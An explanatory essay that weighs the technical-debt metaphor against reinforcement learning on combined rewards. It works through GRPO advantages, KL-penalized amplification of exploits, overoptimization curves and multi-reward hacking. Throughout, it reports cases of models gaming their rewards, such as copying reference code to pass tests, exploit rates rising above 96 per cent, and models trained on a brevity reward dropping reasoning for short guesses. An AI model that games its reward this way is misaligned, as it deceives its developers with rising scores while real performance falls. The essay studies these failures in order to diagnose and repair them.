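# Where the technical debt analogy breaks down for reinforcement learning against rewards

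## What is technical debt in machine learning, and why compare reward signals to it?

Technical debt refers to design or implementation shortcuts that save time now but make software harder to change later. Programmers have used the term since the early 1990s. In 2014 and 2015, a group of Google engineers applied it to machine learning, where the problems come less from careless code than from parts of a system depending on one another in ways nobody intended. Developers of large language models have since met what looks like a very similar problem. Once a model has learned to predict text, they train it further on many signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is short, and whether users like it. Each new signal can change the effect of the existing ones. This makes the comparison to debt appealing, but there are two objections to it. Training against a reward acts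 on existing flaws rather than leaving them unchanged, and the resulting problems may be neither visible nor repayable in the way the word "debt" suggests.

### A metaphor from financial software

Ward Cunningham, a programmer at Wyatt Software, had to explain to his boss why his team kept rewriting a program that already worked. The program, WyCash+, managed portfolios of short-term securities, so he used a comparison from finance. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992). A little debt speeds development if programmers promptly rewrite the code. Otherwise, the time they lose to code that is not quite right counts as interest, and Cunningham warned that the debt could bring a whole engineering organization to a halt. He likened the older practice of working out a program in detail before writing any of it to paying in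 full up front.

In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham describes technical debt as borrowed time. A team ships a program that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, learns from the program's use, and then reworks the code to match what it has learned. He says the team can repay the debt only if the code is clean enough to show what its programmers were thinking when they wrote it. He rejects some later writers' reading of the metaphor as permission to write bad code and tidy it afterwards.

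The principal of a technical debt is the work needed to remove a shortcut, and the interest is the extra work the shortcut causes while it remains. In *Technical Debt*, Martin Fowler (2019) gives the example of a feature that would take four days in well-organized code but takes six in a muddled module. The interest is the two extra days, and the principal is the five days needed to clean up the module. Cleaning up first isn't worthwhile for a single feature, because the total would be nine days instead of six, but it is narrowly worthwhile for three such features, which would take seventeen days instead of eighteen. Fowler also noted that, unlike a bank loan, which accrues interest over time, muddled code creates extra work only when somebody has to change it, so a team can leave an ugly but stable module alone.

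### How machine learning systems run up debt

Sculley and colleagues brought the term into machine learning in a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. In a fuller version published in 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, they argued that a machine learning system has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus system-level problems that the usual repairs to code do not fix.

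Much of this comes from entanglement, which means that changing one input, setting or signal changes how the system uses all the others. For example, if a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, the two inputs carry overlapping information, and training divides the weight between them. If the measurements of floor area become more accurate, retraining shifts weight away from the number of rooms, even though the room data hasn't changed. Sculley and colleagues summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they apply it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection as well as to inputs.

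A team that hesitates to change a working model may instead train a small model to correct its output. For example, a retailer with a model of demand in one country could train a second model to adjust its predictions for a neighboring country, and later a third to correct the second for another market. The Google engineers call such a stack a correction cascade. It eventually leads to an "improvement deadlock," in which making the first model more accurate can make the final predictions worse, because the later models have learned to compensate for its old errors.

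An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. If the retailer's demand model writes its predictions to a shared log and a pricing team starts using them, changes to the model will also move prices, and its maintainers will have no reason to expect it.

Models can also affect the data they later learn from. In a direct feedback loop, a model does this through its own outputs. For example, a news recommender collects clicks only on the articles it displayed. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems affect each other indirectly, through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page where one system selects products and another selects reviews. Improving either system changes where users click, which changes the data the other receives.

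Researchers have since applied the term "technical debt" to software built on language models. *PromptDebt* (2025) classified cases of "self-admitted" technical debt, meaning shortcuts that developers acknowledge in code comments. Badly chosen settings, such as the temperature that controls how random a model's output is, accounted for 45 cases, or 4.46 per cent, and incomplete fine-tuning for 6. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on top of existing models, had the most cases of any framework, so the paper covers debt in the software around a model far more than debt in its training.

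### How developers train a model on several rewards

Pretraining produces a language model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first fine-tune it on example responses and then apply reinforcement learning, which uses scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. Developers give the model a prompt, let it write responses, and rate them according to the reward signals. They then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses or actions, and the loop is called policy optimization.

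Each of the signals, such as correctness, brevity or user approval, is a reward component. The update needs a single number, so developers combine the components into an aggregate reward, most simply as a weighted sum. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, uses this one:

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation + 0.1 × search

The rubric score is a language model's rating of the report against a list of criteria. The other terms reward format, citation quality and use of the search tool. Suppose that the policy writes four reports in answer to one prompt and that they earn the following scores, invented here for illustration:

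| Report | Rubric | Format | Citation | Search | Aggregate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.82 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.40 | −1.63 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The last column uses the rule from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, here 0.60, from the response's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.12. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down, so the update pushes reports A and B up and C down, and does not directly push D either way. The full method can also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's distribution from moving away from the starting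 model's.

Reports A and B get exactly the same push from training, although A has much better content and B made up the difference with formatting and citations. The update depends only on the summed score, so any two responses with the same total get the same push, even if their strengths are quite different. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to this loss of information.

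After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, OpenAI wrote that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour after training. It lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published behaviour guidelines and user approval among the things it tries to reward, and concedes that each signal "has its quirks". There is no agreed method for combining them. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that teams use weighted sums, constraints or a separate rescaling of each component, and tune the choice for each project on the assumption that some setting will work.

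### Mapping one onto the other

Set side by side, the two kinds of system match up as follows.

| Prediction system | Training on rewards | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Reward components | A change to one alters the effect of the others |
| Correction models stacked on an earlier model | Penalty terms added to repair an earlier reward | Every repair complicates the next change |
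| Undeclared consumers of a model's predictions | Later training runs that reuse a model's outputs | A flaw travels to systems whose builders did not choose it |

The terms principal and interest also apply to rewards. The principal would be the work of redesigning the reward and retraining, and the interest would be the extra tuning and testing needed for every later change to the reward.

The match between features and reward components has some experimental support. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) trained a currency-trading agent on seven versions of a reward, each with more components switched on than the last. If the components had acted independently, each useful one should have improved performance. Instead, performance fell from the first version to the second, recovered over the next three, fell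 again at the sixth and was best at the seventh. A trading agent is very different from a language model, but this is entanglement as Sculley and colleagues used the word.

Penalty terms tend to arrive the way correction models do, one complaint at a time. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, documents a reward for an agent that answers questions by searching. The base was a correctness score between 0 and 1, and each of the four other components targeted a specific failure:

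- a reward for answers grounded in the retrieved passages, against guessing from memory
- a penalty on the number of tool calls, against needless searching
- a penalty on near-duplicate queries
- a penalty on malformed tool calls

A repair of this kind can introduce a new fault. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on the CL-bench benchmark from 22.8 to 24.6, but its reasoning and answers grew much longer. The researchers then tried a length penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and cut the reward to zero beyond 16,000. The reasoning became shorter, but accuracy fell to 20.91, lower than before any reinforcement learning. They suspect that the penalty discouraged the long reasoning that some tasks require. A team that wanted to keep the penalty would need another term to offset it, which would start a cascade. The resemblance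 is loose, though, because each model in a correction cascade takes the output of the one below as its input, whereas penalty terms are all in one formula, where an engineer can at least see them.

As for undeclared consumers, OpenAI says the responses it fine-tunes its models on come from humans or existing models. The effects of an earlier reward on an existing model can therefore reach a later model through the training data, without appearing in the later model's own reward. An outside developer who collects a company's model outputs from the web fits the original description of an undeclared consumer better than a company that trains on its own models' outputs. The company knows that it does so, even if nobody has traced which old reward shaped which response.

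Feedback loops fit the comparison very closely. In a recommender, a direct feedback loop is a side effect that engineers try to dampen, for instance by showing some articles at random. Policy optimization works through such a loop, since the policy learns from the responses it generates.

### The objection that debt is passive

One can argue that "debt" is the wrong word for problems in reward signals, because in Fowler's account and most of the Google catalogue it describes a passive coupling. Parts of a system depend on one another, which creates extra work when a person changes one of them. In reinforcement learning, policy optimization also acts on the coupling. The aggregate reward is a stand-in for the intended objective, which is what the developers actually want, and the two will differ somewhere. An output that scores high on the aggregate reward and low on the intended objective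 is an exploit. If the policy produces an exploit even occasionally, training makes it more likely, so it appears more often in the next round of samples and is reinforced again. This requires only sampling, scoring and updating, with no change by an engineer and no intention in the model. Better optimization makes the problem worse, because a method that raises the aggregate reward more effectively also pushes the policy further toward whatever combination of reward components scores well.

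Fowler's team can leave a muddled module alone for as long as nobody needs to edit it. If the argument holds, that advice doesn't apply to a small gap between a team's reward and its intentions while training continues, because training widens the gap.

Verma's search agent shows the pattern in a real run. Nobody edited its five-component reward, yet exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell by about a quarter, from about 26.8 per cent at step 500 to about 19.9 per cent at step 1,000, while the training score climbed to roughly 0.50. This is reward hacking, in which the aggregate reward rises while performance on the intended objective falls. Verma attributes it to adding the components together, which meant that well-grounded, economical searching earned reward whether or not the answer was right. When the run later collapsed into overlong, truncated output, he doubled the permitted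 length, but the collapse came back. This is one practitioner's log of one agent, so it cannot establish how common the problem is.

### The objection that debt can be seen and repaid

The word "debt" also implies a borrower who knows she has borrowed, can look up what she owes, and is clear once she has paid. The crude objection that reward flaws have none of these features is easy to answer, because careful users of the metaphor never claimed that software debt had them. Sculley and colleagues put "hidden" in their title, warned that such debt "compounds silently" and admitted that the metaphor provides no strict metric. Fowler thinks that none of the costs in his own example are objectively measurable. O'Reilly's *On Exactitude in Technical Debt* goes further and calls it a category error to equate technical debt with a sum of money, because the metaphor is about the continuing cost of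 having the debt, not the cost of clearing it.

A better version of the complaint is that a flawed reward produces misleadingly good results, while muddled code causes visible trouble. Interest on muddled code is hard to measure, but programmers notice and grumble when a feature takes six days instead of four. When a model exploits a flaw in its reward, the aggregate reward that developers watch during training goes up. In Verma's run, the dashboard metrics improved throughout the decline, which only a separate test on held-out questions revealed. A team that waits for trouble before looking for a flaw may therefore mistake the flaw for progress.

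Rewriting a bad module removes it from the program, but correcting a reward changes only how future outputs are scored. The policy keeps whatever the old reward trained into it until further training removes it, and any outputs already in another model's training data stay there. Cunningham's condition for repaying technical debt was that the code be clean enough to show what its authors were thinking. A policy is a very large set of numerical weights, and nothing in it marks which tendencies came from the flawed reward in a form an engineer could read and edit.

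## What does policy optimization do with a flaw that a prediction pipeline leaves alone?

Suppose a retailer's demand model misreads prices in a foreign currency, and one order in a thousand has such a price. This error will make about 0.1 per cent of the model's forecasts wrong, and about the same share next year if the mix of orders stays the same, because a bad forecast does not bring in more foreign orders. But in policy optimization, an exploit that begins as one response in a thousand is unlikely to stay that rare, because training reinforces it.

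Even the first update toward an exploit can be large. Suppose a policy makes sixteen attempts at a hard programming task. Fifteen are honest attempts that fail and receive a reward of 0, and one exploits a flaw in the tests and receives 1. Under GRPO, the exploit has an advantage of +3.87, while each failure has −0.26. If eight of the sixteen had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of only +1, so GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare in its group.

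*Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write CUDA kernels (small programs for graphics processors), gives an example. An early 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. The researchers explain that the copies were probably the only responses with a positive reward, so normalization reinforced them disproportionately. They moved to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, but on some tasks it rewrote only the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones in the original library. They then gave zero reward to any response that used the library's operators.

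### How far an exploit can spread under a KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far training can take this. KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from the policy. With a penalty of strength β, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence

One can work out the best possible policy exactly, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

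Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where R(y) is the reward for response y and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

so log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives the optimal policy:

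π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). When one compares an exploit with an ordinary response, Z cancels:

new odds of the exploit = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

An exploit that starts as 0.1 per cent of responses has odds of 1 to 999. If all other responses score equally and the exploit scores 5β more, its odds grow 148-fold and its share rises to about 13 per cent. If the gap is 10β, its odds grow about 22,000-fold and its share rises to about 96 per cent.

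| Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Final share, starting at 0.1% | Final share, starting at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1β | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.003% |
| 3β | 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 5β | 148 | 12.9% | 0.15% |
| 7β | 1,097 | 52.3% | 1.1% |
| 10β | 22,026 | 95.7% | 18.1% |
| 15β | 3.3 million | over 99.9% | 97.0% |

Rarity gives less protection than one might expect, because an exploit that starts out a hundred times rarer needs only about 4.6β more reward to end up with the same share. The setting of β matters as much as the flaw itself. If the exploit scores 0.5 more than everything else, its share is 13 per cent with a penalty of β = 0.1 and 96 per cent with β = 0.05.

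Every additional β of reward gap multiplies the exploit's odds by 2.7, whereas the interest in Fowler's example is a muddled module adding the same two days to every feature.

The formula describes the optimum, which actual training may take a long time to reach. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model gives the highest-scoring response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training drives that response's probability down to almost nothing before it recovers, even though average reward rises throughout, and a KL penalty doesn't prevent this. An exploit's probability could presumably also fall for a while, so the table shows how much amplification the objective favours but can't predict a given run.

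### Why quality rises before it falls

Training usually makes good answers and exploits more likely at the same time. Suppose 79.9 per cent of a model's responses are mediocre and get a reward of 0, 20 per cent are good and get 1, and 0.1 per cent are worthless exploits that get 2. The same formula gives the following optimal policies as the penalty weakens.

| KL penalty β | Average reward | Good answers | Exploits |
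|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 40.3% | 0.5% |
| 1/2 | 0.68 | 63.4% | 2.3% |
| 1/3 | 0.92 | 77.0% | 7.7% |
| 1/4 | 1.15 | 74.3% | 20.3% |
| 1/6 | 1.66 | 33.0% | 66.6% |
| 1/8 | 1.94 | 6.3% | 93.7% |

The average reward rises in every row, but the share of good answers peaks at about 77 per cent and then collapses. Training makes good answers more likely as long as they score above average. Their share starts to fall once exploits lift the average reward above 1, because good answers then score below average and training makes them less likely.

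### Picking the best of n samples

Developers can also use a reward without training on it. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If an exploit outranks everything else, the system returns one whenever the sample contains one. For an exploit with probability p, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 per cent, this probability is 1.6 per cent for n = 16, 9.5 per cent for n = 100 and 63 per cent for n = 1,000. Huang and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show the strength of best-of-n, since (1 − p)ⁿ is also the chance that it misses a rare excellent answer. More samples make it better at finding the answers that score highest, whether or not the developers wanted them.

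Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so an exploit that wins narrowly does as much damage as one that wins by a large margin. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, a tiny reward gap has almost no effect. Best-of-n also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer who turns the selection off is back at 0.1 per cent. In this respect it fits the debt metaphor better than training does, because the extra harm lasts only while someone uses the flawed part.

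### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a more general problem in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to have a positive error. If ten responses are equally good and a reward scores them with random errors of standard deviation 1, the highest score will exceed the response's real quality by about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 responses, the excess is about 3.2. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, in which the winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

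A reward can overstate how much the output has improved without making it worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a reward equal to true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is real, so stronger selection on such a reward never lowers expected quality.

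An error that adds the same constant to every score is even more harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such a reward ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so using it for best-of-n can't cause systematic harm. The constant also cancels in the formula for the KL-penalized optimum. Quality falls when errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs, and exploits are errors of this kind.

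### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. A reward model is trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

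The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were:

- best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects the early improvement, and b reflects how fast overoptimization reduces it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results for samples of 60,000.

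Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 was hardly better than chance. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost as large. This is some evidence that a more capable model does not always exploit a given reward more, although it comes from only two policy sizes. The researchers warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward strategically, and that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

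*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the reinforcement learning curve in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems better established than the exact formula.

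### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Gao and colleagues used learned reward models, but many developers now train against rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions and graded its answers with both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent at about step 240 and began to decline, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent.

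The fall was much steeper on science questions, at about 22 points by step 600. Models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters also declined after their peaks, with no consistent trend by size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Sonnet 4.6 can also misjudge answers. They argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. A judge whose errors changed along with the policy could change the shape, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied. Those criteria pointed to template-like shortcuts.

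*Countdown-Code* (2026) counts the exploits directly. The researchers first fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2 per cent showed reward hacking, and then applied reinforcement learning. All the models started with a hacking rate of nearly zero and learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. For Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the rate peaked at between 80 and 90 per cent during training and exceeded 96 per cent in the final evaluation. In the first table above, going from 0.1 to 96 per cent takes a reward gap of 10β. The observed rise is consistent with the formula but doesn't confirm its exact numbers. The models had also seen examples of the exploit before reinforcement learning began, which made it easier to reach.

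Khalaf and colleagues supply a theory of the turning point. They prove that for best-of-n and a family of similar methods, the true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization gets stronger. This leaves four possible shapes:

- steady improvement
- improvement followed by decline, which is the usual reward hacking curve
- immediate decline
- decline followed by improvement

Steady improvement is one of the four outcomes in the theorem Khalaf and colleagues call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", so the theorem doesn't show that an imperfect reward always leads to hacking. For soft best-of-n, which picks a sample at random but favours high scores, they show that the turning point comes when the covariance between the proxy reward and the true reward falls to zero. The same condition holds for the KL-penalized optimum. In the example with good answers and exploits, it puts the turning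 point where the average reward passes 1.

They also tested how small a flaw can be and still matter. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among its highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. Best-of-n selection eventually lowered the true reward. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent of responses, a well-tuned soft best-of-n did about 10 per cent better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. A reward can score 95 per cent of a model's responses correctly and still fail under selection, because selection concentrates on the other 5 per cent.

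### When amplification stays small

Policy optimization does not always amplify a flaw. If the reward gap is small compared with β, the exploit stays about as common as it was, and the flaw has much the same effect as it would in a prediction pipeline. A gap equal to β, for example, raises the exploit's frequency from 0.1 per cent to only 0.27 per cent. The gap also depends on how much reward honest attempts earn. In the CUDA case, the exploit had such a large advantage because honest attempts earned nothing. A model that often solves the task honestly would gain much less from cheating.

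Without a KL penalty, a small gap protects much less. Nothing then counteracts the reward, so the gap affects how fast the exploit spreads more than how common it eventually becomes. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that when they combined correctness with secondary rewards such as brevity, giving the secondary reward a lower weight delayed the collapse in correctness but did not prevent it.

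A strong KL penalty limits improvement as well as exploits, because the same exponential factor applies to good answers. In the example with three kinds of response, β = 1 holds exploits to 0.5 per cent, but it also holds good answers to 40 per cent, when a weaker penalty would raise them to 77. Huang and colleagues show that the closer developers want to get to the highest possible reward, the weaker the penalty must be, with its strength proportional to the shortfall they will accept.

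There is also evidence that the penalty mostly delays reward hacking. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report a similar result for image generators. Their penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed much the same hacking once they reached the same reward. They judged the hacking by how the images looked, from signs such as missing backgrounds and repeated styles, and did not measure it.

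Total KL divergence is also a crude measure of safety. Best-of-16 moves the output distribution by about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and raises the rate of our exploit from 0.1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. A policy that moved the distribution by the same 1.8 nats solely by favouring the exploit could raise that rate to about 36 per cent.

Some developers also reset the reference, periodically replacing the starting model in the penalty with the current policy. Huang and colleagues, who list DeepSeek among these developers, recommend this because it makes each stage of training easier while still letting the policy move far from the original model. Their analysis assumes that the reward matches what the developers want. If the reward contains an exploit, the multipliers compound across stages. With a gap of 1β, ten stages that each reach their optimum would raise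 the exploit from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent, the same increase as a single stage with a gap of 10β. A penalty that looks strong at every stage may therefore offer little protection over the whole run.

Another approach is to reward the exploit less reliably. Yang and colleagues randomly omitted some rubric criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from its peak by 21.5 points with all criteria in place, 18.0 points with about 30 per cent dropped, and 16.4 points with about half dropped. The improvement was worthwhile, but most of the decline remained.

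That leaves early stopping, which is only useful if developers know when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the right moment to the amount of preference data behind the reward. In their theoretical model, a policy that has moved by a KL divergence of K, using a reward trained on M comparisons, can improve by at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

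Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further risks overoptimization without raising this ceiling. The threshold is logarithmic, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that relationship held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak gain by only about 40 per cent. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. They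 too selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model, and they leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

A developer who lacks such a formula has to find the peak by measuring something other than the training reward. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing the best n needs a sample of true scores. Yang and colleagues found their peak only by using a judge that cost 20 times as much as the one they trained against, and they could afford to run it every 20 steps but not on every response.

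## Can reward components that are each sound be exploited in combination?

The exploits described so far mostly came from faulty measurements, such as tests that a copied program could pass or a judge that accepted template-like answers. Li and colleagues argue that exploits can occur even when every component accurately measures the right thing. If one component checks correctness perfectly and another counts tokens perfectly, their sum can still train a model to give short wrong answers.

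Exploiting a combination of individually sound reward components has been called multi-reward hacking. An aggregate reward exhibits it if, for every policy that maximizes the aggregate, some other policy scores lower on the aggregate but higher on the true reward, meaning what the developers want. Because hacking is defined here as a property of the aggregate, a developer who audits components such as correctness and brevity separately could find nothing wrong with either and still miss the problem.

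### The short guess and the careful solution

Li and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a model answering a single prompt can either give a useless response that earns nothing or use one of two strategies that earn some reward. In their main example, the primary reward is for correctness and the auxiliary reward is for brevity, so the two strategies amount to a short guess and a careful solution.

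The compatibility of the two rewards, η, is the chance that a response satisfies both. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that a careful solution is correct in the remaining cases. A short guess is always brief and is correct with probability η. A careful solution is brief with probability η and correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a careful solution is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

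| | Short guess | Careful solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Chance of being brief | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Equal-weight reward | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| True reward (0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity) | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The guess's lead of 0.045 on the equal-weight reward comes from the 9 per cent of cases in which the careful solution is long and wrong. The careful solution earns nothing in these cases, while the guess still earns 0.5 for brevity. The two strategies earn the same in all other cases. In 10 per cent, both give an answer that is correct and brief. In 81 per cent, the guess is brief but wrong and the careful solution is correct but long, so each earns 0.5. The guess comes out ahead because brevity is easier to achieve than correctness.

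### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under any symmetric rule, meaning one whose total stays the same if the two component scores swap places. The rule must also give a higher reward for one success than for none, and at least as high a reward for two as for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO then drives the probability of the short guess towards 1, even if the careful solution is initially more likely. The proof uses the pairing above. Under GRPO, a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so a strategy that gets at least as high a reward in every paired case, and a higher one in some, has a higher average advantage.

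Guesses can take over late in training. In one calculation, the policy starts with 45 per cent careful solutions, 5 per cent guesses and 50 per cent useless responses. Careful solutions become more common at first, because they score higher than the useless responses and start out far more common than the guesses. The guesses then overtake them and reach 99 per cent after 10,235 updates. The true reward rises and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although neither reward component in this calculation contains any measurement error.

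The theorem gives the end point of training but not the time needed to reach it. With ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, one starting point needs about a million updates, so a real run might stop long before the guess dominates. The proof also uses the average update, ignoring sampling noise, and covers only two binary components on one prompt. Finally, it omits the KL penalty. With that penalty at β = 0.1, a gap of 0.045 would multiply the guess's odds by only about 1.6, according to the exponential formula from the previous section.

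### Giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct

The repair that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays for brevity only if the answer is correct:

gated reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. In the worked case, the short guess now averages 0.10 and the careful solution still averages 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the careful solution for any positive λ, provided careful solutions sometimes succeed.

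To choose which component to trust, the developers first train a copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps. They then trust the component whose copy moved least, per token, from the starting model. The idea is that exploits tend to look very unlike anything the starting model writes. This step picked correctness in every setting, and the copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a component matches the true reward. A team that already knows correctness comes first can skip the step.

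### What happened when they trained real models

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. The brevity reward was 1 for any response under 200 tokens, which is a target that a developer might plausibly set. They measured pass@4, the share of new problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

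| Reward used in training | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness and brevity, weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Brevity credited only when correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With the summed reward, the model stopped reasoning and gave only an answer. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller model trained only on correctness worked it out in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4, while the same model trained on the summed reward answered 1 in eight tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model was correct 20.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and only 22.0 per cent with four, so it was mostly repeating the same guesses.

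The starting model's low score may partly reflect the 512-token limit. Its responses averaged 497 tokens, so the limit probably cut many of them off before they reached an answer. Training on the summed reward improved on that score but did worse than training on correctness alone, which produced a model nearly three times as likely to solve a problem in four attempts as the one trained on the summed reward.

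The summed reward produces a larger share of responses that are both correct and short than correctness alone does. Developers who didn't need any answers over 200 tokens might therefore prefer the guessing model. The gated reward produces a larger share of these responses than either, but loses about five points of pass@4.

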